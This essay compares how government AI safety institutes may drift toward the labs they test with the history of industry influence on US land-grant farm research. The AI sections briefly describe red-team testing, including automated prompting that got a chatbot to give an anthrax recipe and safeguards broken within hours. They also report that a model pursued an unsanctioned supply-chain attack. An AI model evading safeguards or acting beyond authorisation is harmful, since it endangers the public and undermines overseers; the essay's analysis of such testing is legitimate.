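# Mission drift in government AI safety institutes that work with the companies they test

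## What AI safety institutes do and what mission drift means

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and develops testing methods, usually without power to regulate. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. By May 2026 Australia, Canada, France, India and Singapore had similar bodies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institutes test models from labs, the companies that develop frontier models (the most capable general AI models of their time). An institute that wants to examine a frontier model before its release generally has to ask the lab for access. It also relies on the labs for technical knowledge and hires from the same small pool of specialists. By 2024 analysts were asking whether a public body in that position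 can stay impartial. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) listed closeness to industry among the main criticisms of the institutes, but also called it productive.

### Why governments founded them and what they do

Britain provided the model for AI safety institutes. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of three labs in Downing Street: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak later recalled that the pace of development "was surprising even to them". The government announced an expert taskforce that April, and by November had turned it into the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak presented at an international summit at Bletchley Park. The founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that governments cannot write good rules for a technology they do not understand,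 so somebody inside government has to study it first. Sunak has since said that the labs could not do that job themselves because "companies can't be left to mark their own homework". Still, the heads of the labs helped to raise the alarm that led to the institute, so they had some influence on its agenda before it was set up.

Most of the work consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. In one test of safeguards, described by The New York Times, four specialists in London asked a chatbot in various ways for the ingredients of weaponized anthrax, and it refused. The team then ran an algorithm that sent thousands of automated prompts until the chatbot produced a list of materials and equipment and a step-by-step recipe. In a test of ability, the British institute (UK AISI) had models from Anthropic and OpenAI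 attempt a 32-step attack on a corporate network. It found that they could finish much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would need about 20 hours. Pre-deployment testing means running such evaluations before the developer releases the model. Between November 2023 and October 2025, UK AISI tested more than 30 models, before and after release, according to a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

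Araujo and colleagues sort the rest of the institutes' activity into research, standards and cooperation. UK AISI, now called the AI Security Institute, writes testing software called Inspect and gives it away to outside researchers. In October 2026 it published a study of whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from a scientific paper. Two weeks earlier it had published its view of good technical practice for frontier developers. It also advises ministers. In a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in late November 2026, it warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The US center, the Commerce Department's testing body, puts more weight on standards. It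 is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. According to NIST, the commerce secretary directed the center in June 2025 to write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards.

The institutes vary considerably in size. The European Union's AI Office is a different kind of body from the others because it is a regulator as well as a tester.

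| Body | Staff and money | Legal basis | Power over labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US center | $10m a year; about a dozen staff in 2024 | Part of the Commerce Department; no statute of its own as of June 2026 | None; testing is voluntary |
| UK AISI | £66m a year; more than 100 technical staff | Directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None; testing is voluntary |
| EU AI Office | €46.5m in setup funding (2024 figure) | EU AI Act | Regulates AI in the EU market |
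| Japan's institute | Budget unclear in 2024 | Sits under the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation | None |

The British figures come from the AI Security Institute, and the European and Japanese entries come from Araujo and colleagues, whose count of American staff is also two years old. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, although most of the leading labs are American. The gap may widen because the British government promised UK AISI another £120 million in October 2026, though HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not state over how many years.

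### Why most institutes have to ask

The institutes lack these powers because they were founded on the argument that understanding has to come before rules, which favors setting up a research body. A research body inside a ministry can compel a company only if a legislature passes a law giving it that power, and neither Parliament nor Congress has done so for its institute. In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives voted unanimously for a measure that would give the US center its first statutory basis, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

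British ministers have so far treated UK AISI's lack of statutory powers as deliberate policy. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get such powers, the reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), was that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. It did not mention the institute. Pressure has grown since. Researchers and lawmakers at an event in Parliament in September 2026 called for a statutory footing, according to *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said that the government would consider compulsory pre-deployment testing if it seemed useful, according to ITPro's *Reports*. He also called Britain's early access to frontier models "really, really unique". A government with voluntary access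 that almost no other government has would understandably hesitate to replace it with a legal fight.

The institutes also depend on developers because an unreleased AI model sits on its developer's servers and nobody can buy it. A road safety agency, by contrast, can buy a car from a dealer and drive it into a wall without the maker's permission. Once a lab releases a model, a tester can use it as any customer can, but without inside access. If the developer also publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download and examine it. The US center has assessed several Chinese models after their developers published the weights, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which appear in NIST's list of the center's output. Testers therefore need permission most for closed models before release, which is also when a warning would do the most good.

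### Labs as clients

The most direct benefit a lab gets from agreeing to testing is that experts attack its product for free. In spring 2026, UK AISI's red team (specialists who simulate attacks) broke through the safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, and it passes such findings to the companies. "They actually strengthen their system with us," Xander Davies, who leads the team, told The New York Times. Labs can also use the institutes' testing tools and their guidance on good practice, and the US center has explicit orders to help labs with standards. Testing also gives a lab credibility, because it can answer the charge that it grades itself by telling customers, journalists and legislators that a government has examined its model.

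This makes labs clients in the sense that they use what the institute produces, even though taxpayers fund it. That isn't wrong in itself, because when a lab fixes a flaw that a government tester found, everyone the flaw might have harmed benefits. The lab's interest and the public's usually align, but they conflict when the lab would rather not have a useful finding made public, such as that a model isn't ready for release or that an advertised safeguard doesn't work. An institute that has come to measure its success by how much labs value its help will find it harder to deliver such findings.

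### Drift and its neighbors

Mission drift is a lasting shift in whom or what an institution serves, without an open decision to change its purpose. This definition excludes a single softened report, which is not a lasting shift, and changes of method or budget that keep the same beneficiary. It also excludes reforms, good or bad, that someone openly announced and can be held accountable for.

Capture occurs when the parties an institution oversees bend its work toward their own interests. It can cause drift, but drift can also happen without anyone intending it. Suppose an institute stops studying how well chatbots sway political opinions and moves those researchers to work on cyberattack risks. This would be capture if the labs had indicated that early access would be easier to arrange for cyber work. It would be political redirection if a minister found the persuasion research embarrassing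 and ordered it closed. The change would be justified if new models had suddenly become much better at breaking into networks and the director published the evidence and the reasoning. The shift could also happen without anyone deciding on it, because cyber tests are easier to score, the labs answer questions about them promptly, and papers on them get finished. After three years, the persuasion team might have two people left. An outsider comparing the lists of projects before and after would see the same change in all four cases. Telling them apart requires evidence about the reasons for the change and about who raised the matter with whom.

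Real cases can be harder to classify. The British government renamed its institute in February 2025, replacing "safety" with "security", and Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. A minister made that choice publicly and gave a reason. The events around the US center in autumn 2026 are less clear. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might alter or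 mute findings in deference to the tech industry, while others thought the center might gain prominence and money. If the critics are right, this would be both political redirection and capture, because a politician would be acting on the industry's wishes. But an informal reporting line is poor evidence of whose wishes are being followed.

A justified change of priority may well suit the companies, so a decision that pleases a lab is not suspect for that reason alone. The test is whether the institute would have made the change even if the labs had opposed it. Nobody can observe that directly, so observers have to infer it from the institute's public reasons and the timing of the change.

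### How capture works

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of capture in AI policy. It defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and that industry brought about through an identifiable channel of influence. This excludes bad outcomes that industry did not influence, as well as ordinary industry participation that leads to no bad outcome, which the paper treats as inevitable and often desirable. The paper is about regulation, so its definition needs some adapting for an institute that issues no rules. For an institute, the captured outcome would be something like a test it never ran, a warning it toned down, or a result it held back until after the launch.

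Wei and colleagues list 15 channels of influence and, in 17 interviews in early 2024, asked experts which ones mattered in AI policy. Agenda-setting, which means steering which problems officials think about and how they frame them, came up most often, in 15 interviews. For example, a company might persuade officials that the danger lies with the people who misuse its model, so that they regulate users instead of the developer. Interviewees also mentioned that companies can set the default measurements. For an institute, this is perhaps the most important form of agenda-setting, because whoever designs a measurement decides what counts as a dangerous result. Private firms do design measurements for government. Scale AI, which supplies data and testing services to AI developers, published a benchmark for chemical risk in October 2026 through a partnership with the US center, according to FedScoop's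 *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). This isn't evidence of capture, since the firm may simply have had the necessary expertise in chemistry, but it shows where agenda-setting could occur without lobbying.

Information management, as Wei and colleagues call it, came up in nine interviews. A company does this when it shares some facts with officials and withholds or distorts others, for example by presenting a product's benefits but not its risks. Institutes are exposed to this because they rely on labs to supply the models they test. If a lab supplies a version that differs from the one it will sell, or supplies it four days before launch, the institute's report can be entirely accurate and still mislead. Trade secrecy or a rushed release schedule would have the same effect, even if the lab didn't intend to mislead anyone.

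The remaining channels are more familiar from other industries:

- Advocacy, which 13 interviews mentioned, is direct persuasion, such as a private meeting between a lobbyist and a legislator.
- A company can shape incentives, for instance by hiring a legislator's chief of staff. Others in the office then know where a good job might come from.
- Information overload works by volume: an industry group organizes so many similar comments on a proposed rule that officials cannot weigh them all.
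- Cultural capture works through shared background and company. A regulator who regularly plays golf with trade association executives starts to see policy as they do.
- Academic capture, which ten interviews mentioned, is indirect. A company pays for a university lab, and officials later rely on that lab's professors for independent advice.

Wei and colleagues describe companies that grow so close to their private auditors that the audits stop working. This is one of the less discussed items on the list, but it may fit the institutes best. Institutes are public bodies, but they work with companies much as private auditors do. They visit repeatedly, handle confidential material, and deal with a company that can make the next visit pleasant or difficult.

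These counts suggest which channels informed people were watching, but they don't measure how often any channel succeeds. The researchers did not approach anyone then working at a company that builds general-purpose models, and they asked about policy in general rather than about testing bodies. Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy at that time.

### Closeness and dependence

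Oversight requires an overseer that can independently evaluate what it oversees. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) treats this ability as the foundation of every other form of control. AI labs hold much of the knowledge needed for such evaluation, so an institute that kept its distance from them would avoid their influence but know fairly little about the systems it tests.

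Close ties with a company can give an institute access that outsiders don't get. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but kept it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. A university or campaign group with no ties to Anthropic could not have tested the model. But Anthropic could also have refused UK AISI, and it can refuse next time. This can influence officials even if no one makes a threat, because an official writing harsh criticism of one model knows the institute will want access to the next one in a few months.

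The extent of the AI Security Institute's access is uncertain. The institute says it has "privileged access" to the labs' development approaches, but The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how top models are trained and created. Both can be true if the labs describe their approach in general terms and withhold the details, in which case the labs decide how much to share.

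UK AISI's public record is fairly reassuring about whether dependence on the companies has made its testing less strict. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. In October 2026 it published an inquiry into why Anthropic's Mythos 5, a later model in the same line, had pursued an unsanctioned attack on a software supply chain, even though the subject was unflattering to Anthropic. The labs also need the institute to be credible, because a government's approval is less useful to them if everyone knows it is automatic. But UK AISI keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies, so the public record includes only what it chose to publish.

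The institutes are only three years old, so a slow change of loyalties would be hard to see even if it had begun. American agricultural research has a longer record. The land-grant system, a public network of agricultural colleges, experiment stations (the colleges' research arms) and extension services, had public money, a public purpose and close working ties to industry. Critics, most famously Jim Hightower in 1972, charged that it had come to serve large agribusiness, and reforms followed, so researchers can study the accusation, the data behind it and the attempted remedies. The comparison is limited because agricultural colleges served the users of technology, while safety institutes test its makers. Farmers neglected by a college missed out on help that their rivals got, but a lenient institute may leave people exposed to a danger nobody told them about. The farm case is a good guide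 to how a public research body can change whom it serves without deciding to, but it is less useful for understanding bargaining over access, which had no real equivalent in agriculture because agronomists did not need a manufacturer's permission to study a field.

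## How land-grant research came to favor large agribusiness

Congress set up the land-grant system in three steps. The Morrill Act of 1862 gave land to states that would found colleges for ordinary people, especially the children of farmers and industrial workers. The Hatch Act of 1887 added federal money for experiment stations at those colleges. The Smith-Lever Act of 1914 created the extension service, whose county agents bring research results to farmers. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology, described the system's legal mission in *Institutional Change Within the Land-Grant System* (1992) as educating the masses, applying research to society's problems and reaching people outside the colleges.

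Congress also passed the Hatch Act to increase the food supply. Before 1887 few states spent much on agricultural research, and in time farm output fell behind demand and food prices rose. Stations that worked on raising yields were therefore doing what Congress had asked. A critic who alleges mission drift has to show that the stations pursued a kind of productivity that only some farmers could use, and neglected the rest of rural life. The formula in force around 1990 distributed at least 52 percent of the federal money according to each state's share of the country's rural and farm population, whether or not that state's station did anything for those residents.

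### Hightower's count

On May 31, 1972, the Agribusiness Accountability Project, an advocacy group in Washington, released *Hard Tomatoes, Hard Times* (Hightower, 1972). The group's director, Jim Hightower, a former Senate aide from Texas, argued in the report that land-grant colleges put almost all their effort into work that profited large corporations, and ignored or harmed most other rural people. His task force, with Susan DeMarco as research coordinator, gathered the material in Washington, by correspondence and on nine campuses: the University of California, Cornell, the University of Florida, Iowa State, the University of Maryland, Michigan State, North Carolina State, Purdue and Texas A&M.

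Hightower's central evidence comes from US Department of Agriculture (USDA) data that classified the experiment stations' research by subject and measured it in scientist-years. In fiscal 1969 the stations put nearly 6,000 scientist-years into research. Hightower counted 289 of them, less than 5 percent, as "people-oriented", and added that the stations had done more of this work in 1966. He then compared pairs of subjects.

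| Subject | Scientist-years | Subject Hightower set against it | Scientist-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological efficiency of crops | 1,129 | Rural income | 18 |
| Insects, diseases and weeds in crops | 842 | Keeping toxic residues out of food | 95 |
| Ornamental plants, turf and trees | 200 | Rural housing | 7 |
| Management of livestock and poultry | 88 | Rural institutions | 45 |
| Efficiency of marketing firms and systems | 68 | Causes and remedies of rural poverty | 17 |

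The numbers rested on USDA's own classification, so the colleges could hardly dispute them. But the categories record what a scientist studied, not who gained from it. Work on a wheat disease can help a family with 50 acres, a corporation with 5,000 and anyone who buys bread. Hightower complained that most of the housing research served architects, builders and lumber companies. If he was right, even the seven scientist-years on rural housing overstate what the colleges did for rural people.

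Hightower also criticized the people-oriented research that did exist. One of his examples is a Cornell study, which found that homemakers with jobs have less time for housework. If this research was as useless as he thought, more of it would have done rural families little good, and the 5 percent figure is somewhat weaker evidence for his argument.

A bigger weakness is that a count for one year cannot show drift. Hightower's only comparison over time runs from 1966 to 1969. To show that the stations had moved away from their founding mission, he would have needed similar counts from, say, the 1920s. The table does show how little research effort went to rural poverty when, by his figures, 14 million rural Americans were poor.

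His figures on the extension service are better evidence because they count recipients. Extension agents gave more than half of their work to the quarter of farmers with annual sales above $10,000. The other 2.4 million farmers shared the rest, so farmers in the top quarter got, on average, at least three times as much attention as other farmers. Agents may have gone to the farmers who asked for advice and acted on it. But the law created the service for all rural people, and the farmers with the lowest sales presumably had the least money to buy advice elsewhere.

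### How companies took part

Hightower described several ways companies took part in the colleges' work, the most direct of which was the joint project. John Deere, International Harvester, Massey-Ferguson, Allis-Chalmers and J. I. Case worked with college engineers almost continually. The companies contributed money and some of their own research staff, then built the results into their machines.

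Some companies also received exclusive licenses to make and sell products that taxpayers had helped to develop. Hightower's main example is DES, a growth hormone for cattle. Iowa State discovered and patented its use and earned about $2.9 million, while Eli Lilly, the only licensee, sold about $60 million worth. A company that paid for research through a college's foundation normally got the first chance at a license. For other patents, Purdue drew up a list of "responsible" companies and approached them one at a time until one accepted.

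Industry gave the experiment stations $12 million for research in 1969, a small sum beside the roughly $750 million a year that taxpayers spent on the whole land-grant system, including teaching and extension. Hightower conceded that the grants were not huge but argued that they were enough to steer research that the public paid for. This is plausible, because a company that covers the extra cost of one project can influence the use of a professor, a laboratory and land that the state already pays for. But he offered little evidence that it happened. He showed, for example, that chemical, drug and oil companies supplied 54 percent of the research money that Florida's agricultural institute got from industry in 1970, but not what its scientists would have studied without that money.

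Outsiders had almost no evidence with which to test Hightower's claim about leverage, partly because colleges and stations disclosed so little about their funding. At least 23 colleges had set up foundations to receive research money, and these foundations did not have to report who gave it, how much, for what purpose or on what terms. Most of the stations' annual reports did not list the cost of individual projects, and very few identified the source of the money.

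The evidence on consultation is firmer because committees keep lists of members. Between 1965 and 1969, 32 national task forces drew up a program for agricultural research, and 17 of them had advisers from outside USDA and the colleges. All but one of those advisers came from industry. General Foods advised on rice, Quaker Oats on wheat and Procter & Gamble on soybeans. The exception was a representative of the National Wildlife Federation on the land-use task force, which also had a representative from a minerals company.

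The same imbalance appeared in the design of machines. College staff asked large growers, machinery makers and food processors to help plan mechanization projects and, according to Hightower, asked nobody else. He thought small farmers would have requested cheaper and simpler machines, equipment for smaller acreages, and help with buying machinery jointly. Farmworkers would presumably have asked for retraining. No rule excluded either group, but neither had a trade association that regularly sent an engineer to the campus, and the colleges did not seek them out.

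### The tomato harvester

The mechanical tomato harvester became the standard example in this argument, and later the subject of a lawsuit against the University of California. Work on it began long before any company had a machine to sell. According to UC Davis' *Tomato industry saviors*, the plant breeder Jack Hanna started developing tomatoes in 1942 that would ripen at the same time and survive rough handling. The engineer Coby Lorenzen joined him in 1949 to work on the machine, and a group at Michigan State pursued the same idea.

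The early harvester cut the plants at ground level and lifted them into a shaker that separated the fruit from the vines. Twelve workers rode along and sorted out green tomatoes and clods of earth. Harvesting a ton this way took 2.9 hours of labor, 60 percent less than picking by hand, according to Choices, a magazine on farm economics.

The machine spread slowly at first and then quickly. According to The Henry Ford's *Contradictory Impacts*, 25 harvesters picked about half of one percent of California's tomato crop in 1961, and 250 picked 20 percent in 1965. A year later 512 machines picked 70 percent, and by 1970 practically the whole crop was mechanized. The timing owed a lot to politics. Growers had relied on the Bracero program, which brought in Mexican workers for the season. When it ended in 1964, growers suddenly needed the machine and the tomato that Hanna and Lorenzen had ready.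 Miyao and Hartsough (2010) point out in *History of Mechanized Harvesting of Processing Tomatoes in California* that the program's end hastened the change.

Many growers could not afford a tomato harvester. Hightower put the price at $23,000, more than the yearly sales of 87 percent of American farmers, and a grower needed a lot of land to recover that cost. Ildi Carlisle-Cummins, writing on a UC Davis site, reports that within five years of the harvester's release, 4,428 of California's 5,000 tomato growers had gone out of business and, by one estimate, 32,000 farmworkers had lost their jobs. (Carlisle-Cummins gives the fall in growers as 82 percent, but the numbers work out to 89.) The figures are rough, and some of those growers may have switched to another crop. The Berkeley economist William Metzler reported that mechanization also shortened the working year of those who stayed in farm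 work, and that many farm families came to rely on welfare for part of each year, according to *No Hands Touch the Land*, an article in the activist magazine *Science for the People*.

In *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, the economists Schmitz and Seckler (1970) compared the gains from the harvester with all public and private spending on its development. They found a gross social return of around 1,000 percent, or about ten dollars for each dollar spent on research. The return would still have been highly favorable if those who gained had compensated displaced workers for their lost wages.

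Economists call this a compensation test. A project passes if those who gain could fully repay those who lose and still come out ahead. The gross return is the total gain divided by the cost of the research. The net return subtracts the workers' lost wages from the gain first. Suppose research costs $1 million and yields gains of $10 million, while workers lose $4 million (the last figure is invented). The winners could repay the workers in full and keep $6 million, or pay nothing and keep $10 million while the workers are $4 million poorer. The net gain is $6 million in both cases because the payment only moves money from one group to the other, so the result of the test doesn't depend on whether the winners pay.

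Schmitz and Seckler observed that the California pickers neither demanded nor received compensation because they had no organization. The two economists concluded that the country needed policies to share the benefits and costs of new technology more fairly. Unlike the scientist-year figures, the harvester case shows that a research body can choose projects with excellent total returns, defend each one honestly, and still move money from people who have no voice in its decisions to people who do.

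Two serious replies lower the estimate of the harm. The first is that the pickers might have lost their jobs anyway. By one common account, which UC Davis favors, the harvester saved an industry that would otherwise have moved to Mexico. The second is that the losses were smaller, and harder to compensate, than a count of jobs suggests. According to *Labor Displacement and Public Policy*, some 700,000 people did paid farm work in California each year, but the vast majority did it for fewer than ten days. Most had other income, which limited what they lost when a machine took over one crop. A compensation scheme would have had to exclude these casual workers, or it would have tempted people to pick for a few days just to qualify. Neither reply explains why the university planned the machine with growers and manufacturers but left out the workers it would replace.

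### Industry's share after 1980

Hightower's $12 million figure predates the period when, by most accounts, industry money took over. In 1980 Congress let universities keep the patents on inventions they made with federal funds, and public budgets no longer grew as they had. The strongest claim about what followed comes from the advocacy group Food & Water Watch, whose *Corporate Influence Over University Agricultural Research* (2012) says that private donations supplied nearly a quarter of the money for agricultural research at land-grant universities by 2010. In 2009 private sources gave $822 million, compared with $645 million from USDA.

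Both comparisons depend on what counts as industry. Food & Water Watch followed USDA in grouping all non-public money, including money from charities and foundations, into one category. It then called the whole category industry funding because, it said, agribusiness supplies most of it. The comparison with USDA also leaves out the states, the largest single source. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, states appropriated $1.1 billion for this research in 2012, while industry, product sales and all other non-federal sources provided about $750 million. That $750 million is about a quarter of the total, so the group's headline figure is accurate under its very broad definition of industry funding.

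Narrower definitions give smaller and much steadier shares. Schimmelpfennig and Heisey (2009), in *U.S. Public Agricultural Research*, traced funding from 1980 to 2005 using USDA's research database, which records what companies pay under agreements with the stations. The sociologists Fred Buttel and Jessica Goldberger instead surveyed the scientists in 1989 and 1996. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *As USDA Funding Lags, University Ag Researchers Turn To Other Federal Agencies* summarizes their results. Barham, Foltz and Melo, in *The enduring pursuit of public science at U.S. land-grant universities*, extended the series to 2015 at all 52 of the original land-grant universities.

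| What counts as industry money | Year | Share of research funds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments from companies to experiment stations | 1982 | 6.0% | *Institutional Change Within the Land-Grant System* |
| Payments from companies to experiment stations | 1990 | 7.1% | *Institutional Change Within the Land-Grant System* |
| Company agreements, all state-level research | 2005 | about 7.5% | Schimmelpfennig and Heisey |
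| Companies and commodity groups, surveyed scientists | 1989 | 15.6% | University of Wisconsin-Madison |
| Companies and commodity groups, surveyed scientists | 1996 | 16.8% | University of Wisconsin-Madison |
| Companies and commodity groups, surveyed scientists | 2005 and 2015 | 16–17% | Barham and colleagues |
| All non-government money, including product sales | 2012 | about 25% | USDA Economic Research Service |

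The estimates are more consistent than the dispute over them suggests. Food & Water Watch examined grant records at three universities and found that agribusiness, its trade associations and its foundations supplied 72 percent of the universities' non-public money. If that proportion held nationally, the estimate of a quarter would fall to about 18 percent, close to what the scientists reported. Some of the industry money comes from farmers. South Dakota's wheat growers, for instance, pay a levy of 1.5 cents a bushel, and about 40 percent of it funds research at the state university.

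Schimmelpfennig and Heisey found that non-government contributions to the stations rose by over 70 percent after inflation between 1980 and 2005, while state appropriations ended the period lower than they began. But industry's share of funding did not rise much, because grants from federal agencies other than USDA more than tripled. Reliance on private money also varied considerably between departments. Between 2006 and 2010, according to Food & Water Watch, private sources supplied 48 percent of grant money in Iowa State's agronomy department and more than half in soil and crop sciences at Texas A&M. These percentages cover only grants, so they overstate dependence in departments where the state pays the salaries. Still, a young agronomist at Iowa State would have had good reason to care what seed companies thought.

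### What the money does to research

The best evidence that private money changes what scientists study comes from a national survey of university bioscientists. *Research Choice and Finance in University Bioscience* (Buccola, Ervin and Yang, 2009) found that private support encourages more applied work and public support more basic work. It also tested whether private funding leads to more discoveries whose owners can keep others from using them. After controlling for how basic the research was, it found no significant effect from an extra dollar of either private or public funding. Scientists' professional norms also substantially influenced what they studied.

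Barham and colleagues also reached a reassuring conclusion. They asked scientists to rate, from one to five, how important various factors were in choosing research problems. Enjoyment of the work averaged 4.46 and scientific curiosity 4.14, while requests from clients averaged 2.82 and the marketability of the product 2.33. The pattern changed little between 1989 and 2015.

These are scientists' descriptions of themselves, and they can be sincere but incomplete, because a researcher can follow curiosity while choosing only among problems that somebody will pay for. Buttel and Goldberger found that between 1979 and 1996, the availability of money rose from ninth to fourth place among scientists' reasons for choosing a topic. More scientists also came to worry that ties with industry would steer research toward industry's needs and inhibit open communication, although those ties had not increased.

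Companies also influenced research in ways that funding figures don't show. Plant scientists once needed only seed and a field, but licenses on patented seeds can forbid research without the owner's approval. In 2009, 26 university scientists, most of them at land-grant universities, told the Environmental Protection Agency that such terms prevented independent research on many critical questions. They withheld their names because they feared losing private research money. Food & Water Watch describes another case, in which professors funded by the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred found that a new genetically engineered corn killed beneficial beetles, and the company barred them from publishing. AI safety institutes are in a similar position because they need companies' permission to test unreleased models.

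Other pressure was political. In 2002, after two dozen scientists completed a study of emissions from livestock operations, the Farm Bureau, the largest farm lobby, demanded a meeting with the professors, and the university soon distanced itself from the study. In 2017, Iowa's governor ended funding for a center at Iowa State that had studied sustainable farming for three decades. Indiana Public Media reported both cases, and The Counter's *Academics across the country say agribusiness has outsize influence on their research* collected similar accounts of pressure on deans and state legislatures. These accounts show that ending company grants would not have stopped the pressure, though they don't establish how common it is.

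### What the defenders can claim

Hightower took his case to the Senate three weeks after publishing it. The record of the hearing, the U.S. Senate Subcommittee on Migratory Labor's *Farmworkers in Rural America, 1971-1972* (1972), opens with Senator Adlai Stevenson III asking whom the colleges served and whether they should disclose more about industry's contributions. Stevenson promised testimony from both sides, but he had already remarked that USDA's attitude was hard to tell from that of the agribusiness giants. The first day's witness list included nobody from the nine campuses. The only college president listed was R. D. Morrison of Alabama A&M, one of the Black land-grant colleges, which together received less than 1 percent of the system's money.

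The same volume also contains material that supports the defense. It reprints part of a 1969 USDA study of mechanization in the tobacco industry that emphasized how workers would adjust. Hightower had written that displaced farmworkers got no research to help them cope with the change. USDA's economists had at least noticed the problem, though a study helps workers far less than retraining or unemployment pay would.

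The colleges' strongest argument is the value of their research. *Investment in U.S. Public Agricultural Research and Development Has Fallen* (Nelson and Fuglie, 2022) reports that public agricultural research generated about $20 in benefits for every dollar spent between 1900 and 2011. For the experiment stations alone, the National Academies give an average of $32, ranging from $10 to $69 by state. Few public programs could match even half these returns. Much of the benefit reached people as cheaper food, which matters most to poor households because they spend the largest share of their income on it, and by that measure the 1,129 scientist-years spent on crops were also people-oriented.

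Hightower accepted that the colleges had made American farming enormously productive, but he argued that family farms could have supplied food just as plentiful, cheap and good. He gave no figures for this claim, and it is the weakest step in his case. High returns on the research are compatible with heavy losses for pickers and small growers, because they combine gains and losses across the whole country, as the compensation test does. They also don't show whether a station that had put 100 scientist-years into cheap machinery for small farms would have earned $25 on the dollar or $2, because no station tried it on that scale.

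The Office of Technology Assessment recorded a different complaint. It found that research at the colleges had become more basic over time and more concerned with advancing each discipline than with solving society's problems. On this account, the scientists had drifted toward the priorities of their academic colleagues, and industry had little to do with it. Both kinds of drift could happen at once in different departments, and either would have had much the same result for a small farmer.

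### Whether the drift needed industry money

Industry money cannot have been the main cause. The imbalance already existed in 1969, when companies contributed $12 million, and their share of research funds has changed little since the 1980s. Public spending was similarly unbalanced. In 2010 USDA spent $212 million on research into corn, soybeans, wheat and cotton, and $204 million on all fruits and vegetables, which make up almost half the value of American crops. That comparison comes from Food & Water Watch, which argued that corporate funding had corrupted the system. Some of the most unequal treatment had nothing to do with companies. In 1971, white colleges received 99.5 percent of the USDA money in the 16 states that had both white and Black land-grant colleges.

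A shared outlook explains more than funding does. Hightower himself thought that large growers mattered to the colleges less for their grants and equipment than for their vision of how farming should work, which the scientists already held. The tomato harvester fits this account. Hanna began breeding a tomato that machines could harvest in 1942, apparently on his own initiative, and the university had been running the project for years when manufacturers joined it.

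Uneven consultation then turned this outlook into specific research projects. Large growers and processors sat on the committees, answered the engineers' questions and could use the results. The number of US farms fell from 5.4 million in 1950 to 2.9 million in 1970, so scientists who kept asking their most active users what they needed would have ended up working for larger and larger farms. This is an inference from the membership lists and the outcome, since nobody tested whether committees half-filled with pickers and small farmers would have chosen differently. But it fits the timing of the shift, and the growth in industry funding after 1980 came too late to explain it.

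Industry money still had some influence. It drew scientists toward applied questions, and where companies paid for half of a department's grants, scientists had a reason not to offend them. Joint projects gave machinery makers a direct role in design. Exclusive licenses made a few companies rich, but patents and licenses brought in less than 0.3 percent of scientists' research funds in 2005 and 2015, too little to have driven the scientists' choices.

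The Center for Food Safety at the University of Georgia offers companies seats on its board of advisers for $20,000. In MPR News' *Report suggests corporate donations threaten academic rigor, independence* (2012), the center's director, Michael Doyle, rejected the idea that this gave them undue influence, saying that corporate support was only 10 percent of the research budget. But he also described an older channel of industry influence, in which researchers ask companies what interests them. "Industry does not tell me how to spend that money," Doyle said. "But I ask the industry, 'What are the areas you are interested in?'"

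## What the agricultural reforms changed

Between 1977 and 2000, Congress, USDA and a California judge tried to make public farm research serve more people. Congress declared that farm programs must not disadvantage family farms, set up separate programs for small and sustainable farming, and later told colleges to consult a wider public. An agriculture secretary questioned federal spending on labor-saving machines, and advocates for small farmers sued the University of California. These efforts produced reports, procedures and some useful small programs, but the evidence suggests that most of the research changed little.

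### A family-farm clause nobody could enforce

Congress stated its support for family farms most clearly in the Food and Agriculture Act of 1977. In a clause now in Title 7 of the U.S. Code, it reaffirmed a "historical policy" of encouraging family farms and declared that any large expansion of corporate farming would harm the nation. Its "express intent" was that no farm program should put family farms at an unfair economic disadvantage, though it did not want officials to run the programs exclusively for them.

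Applied strictly, the clause could have changed what the experiment stations did, since a station that developed only machines most farmers could not afford would arguably have broken it. But Congress named no official to review programs against the clause, set no penalty, and did not define a family farm. Bob Bergland, then secretary of agriculture, complained about the missing definition in the foreword to USDA's *A Time to Choose* (1981), a study of who owned and ran American farms. He wrote that Congress had added the clause in the final steps of passing the act, which otherwise treated farmers as if they were all alike. The missing definition was a serious gap because, as Bergland also noted, families ran almost all of the largest farms and could claim the same protection as small ones.

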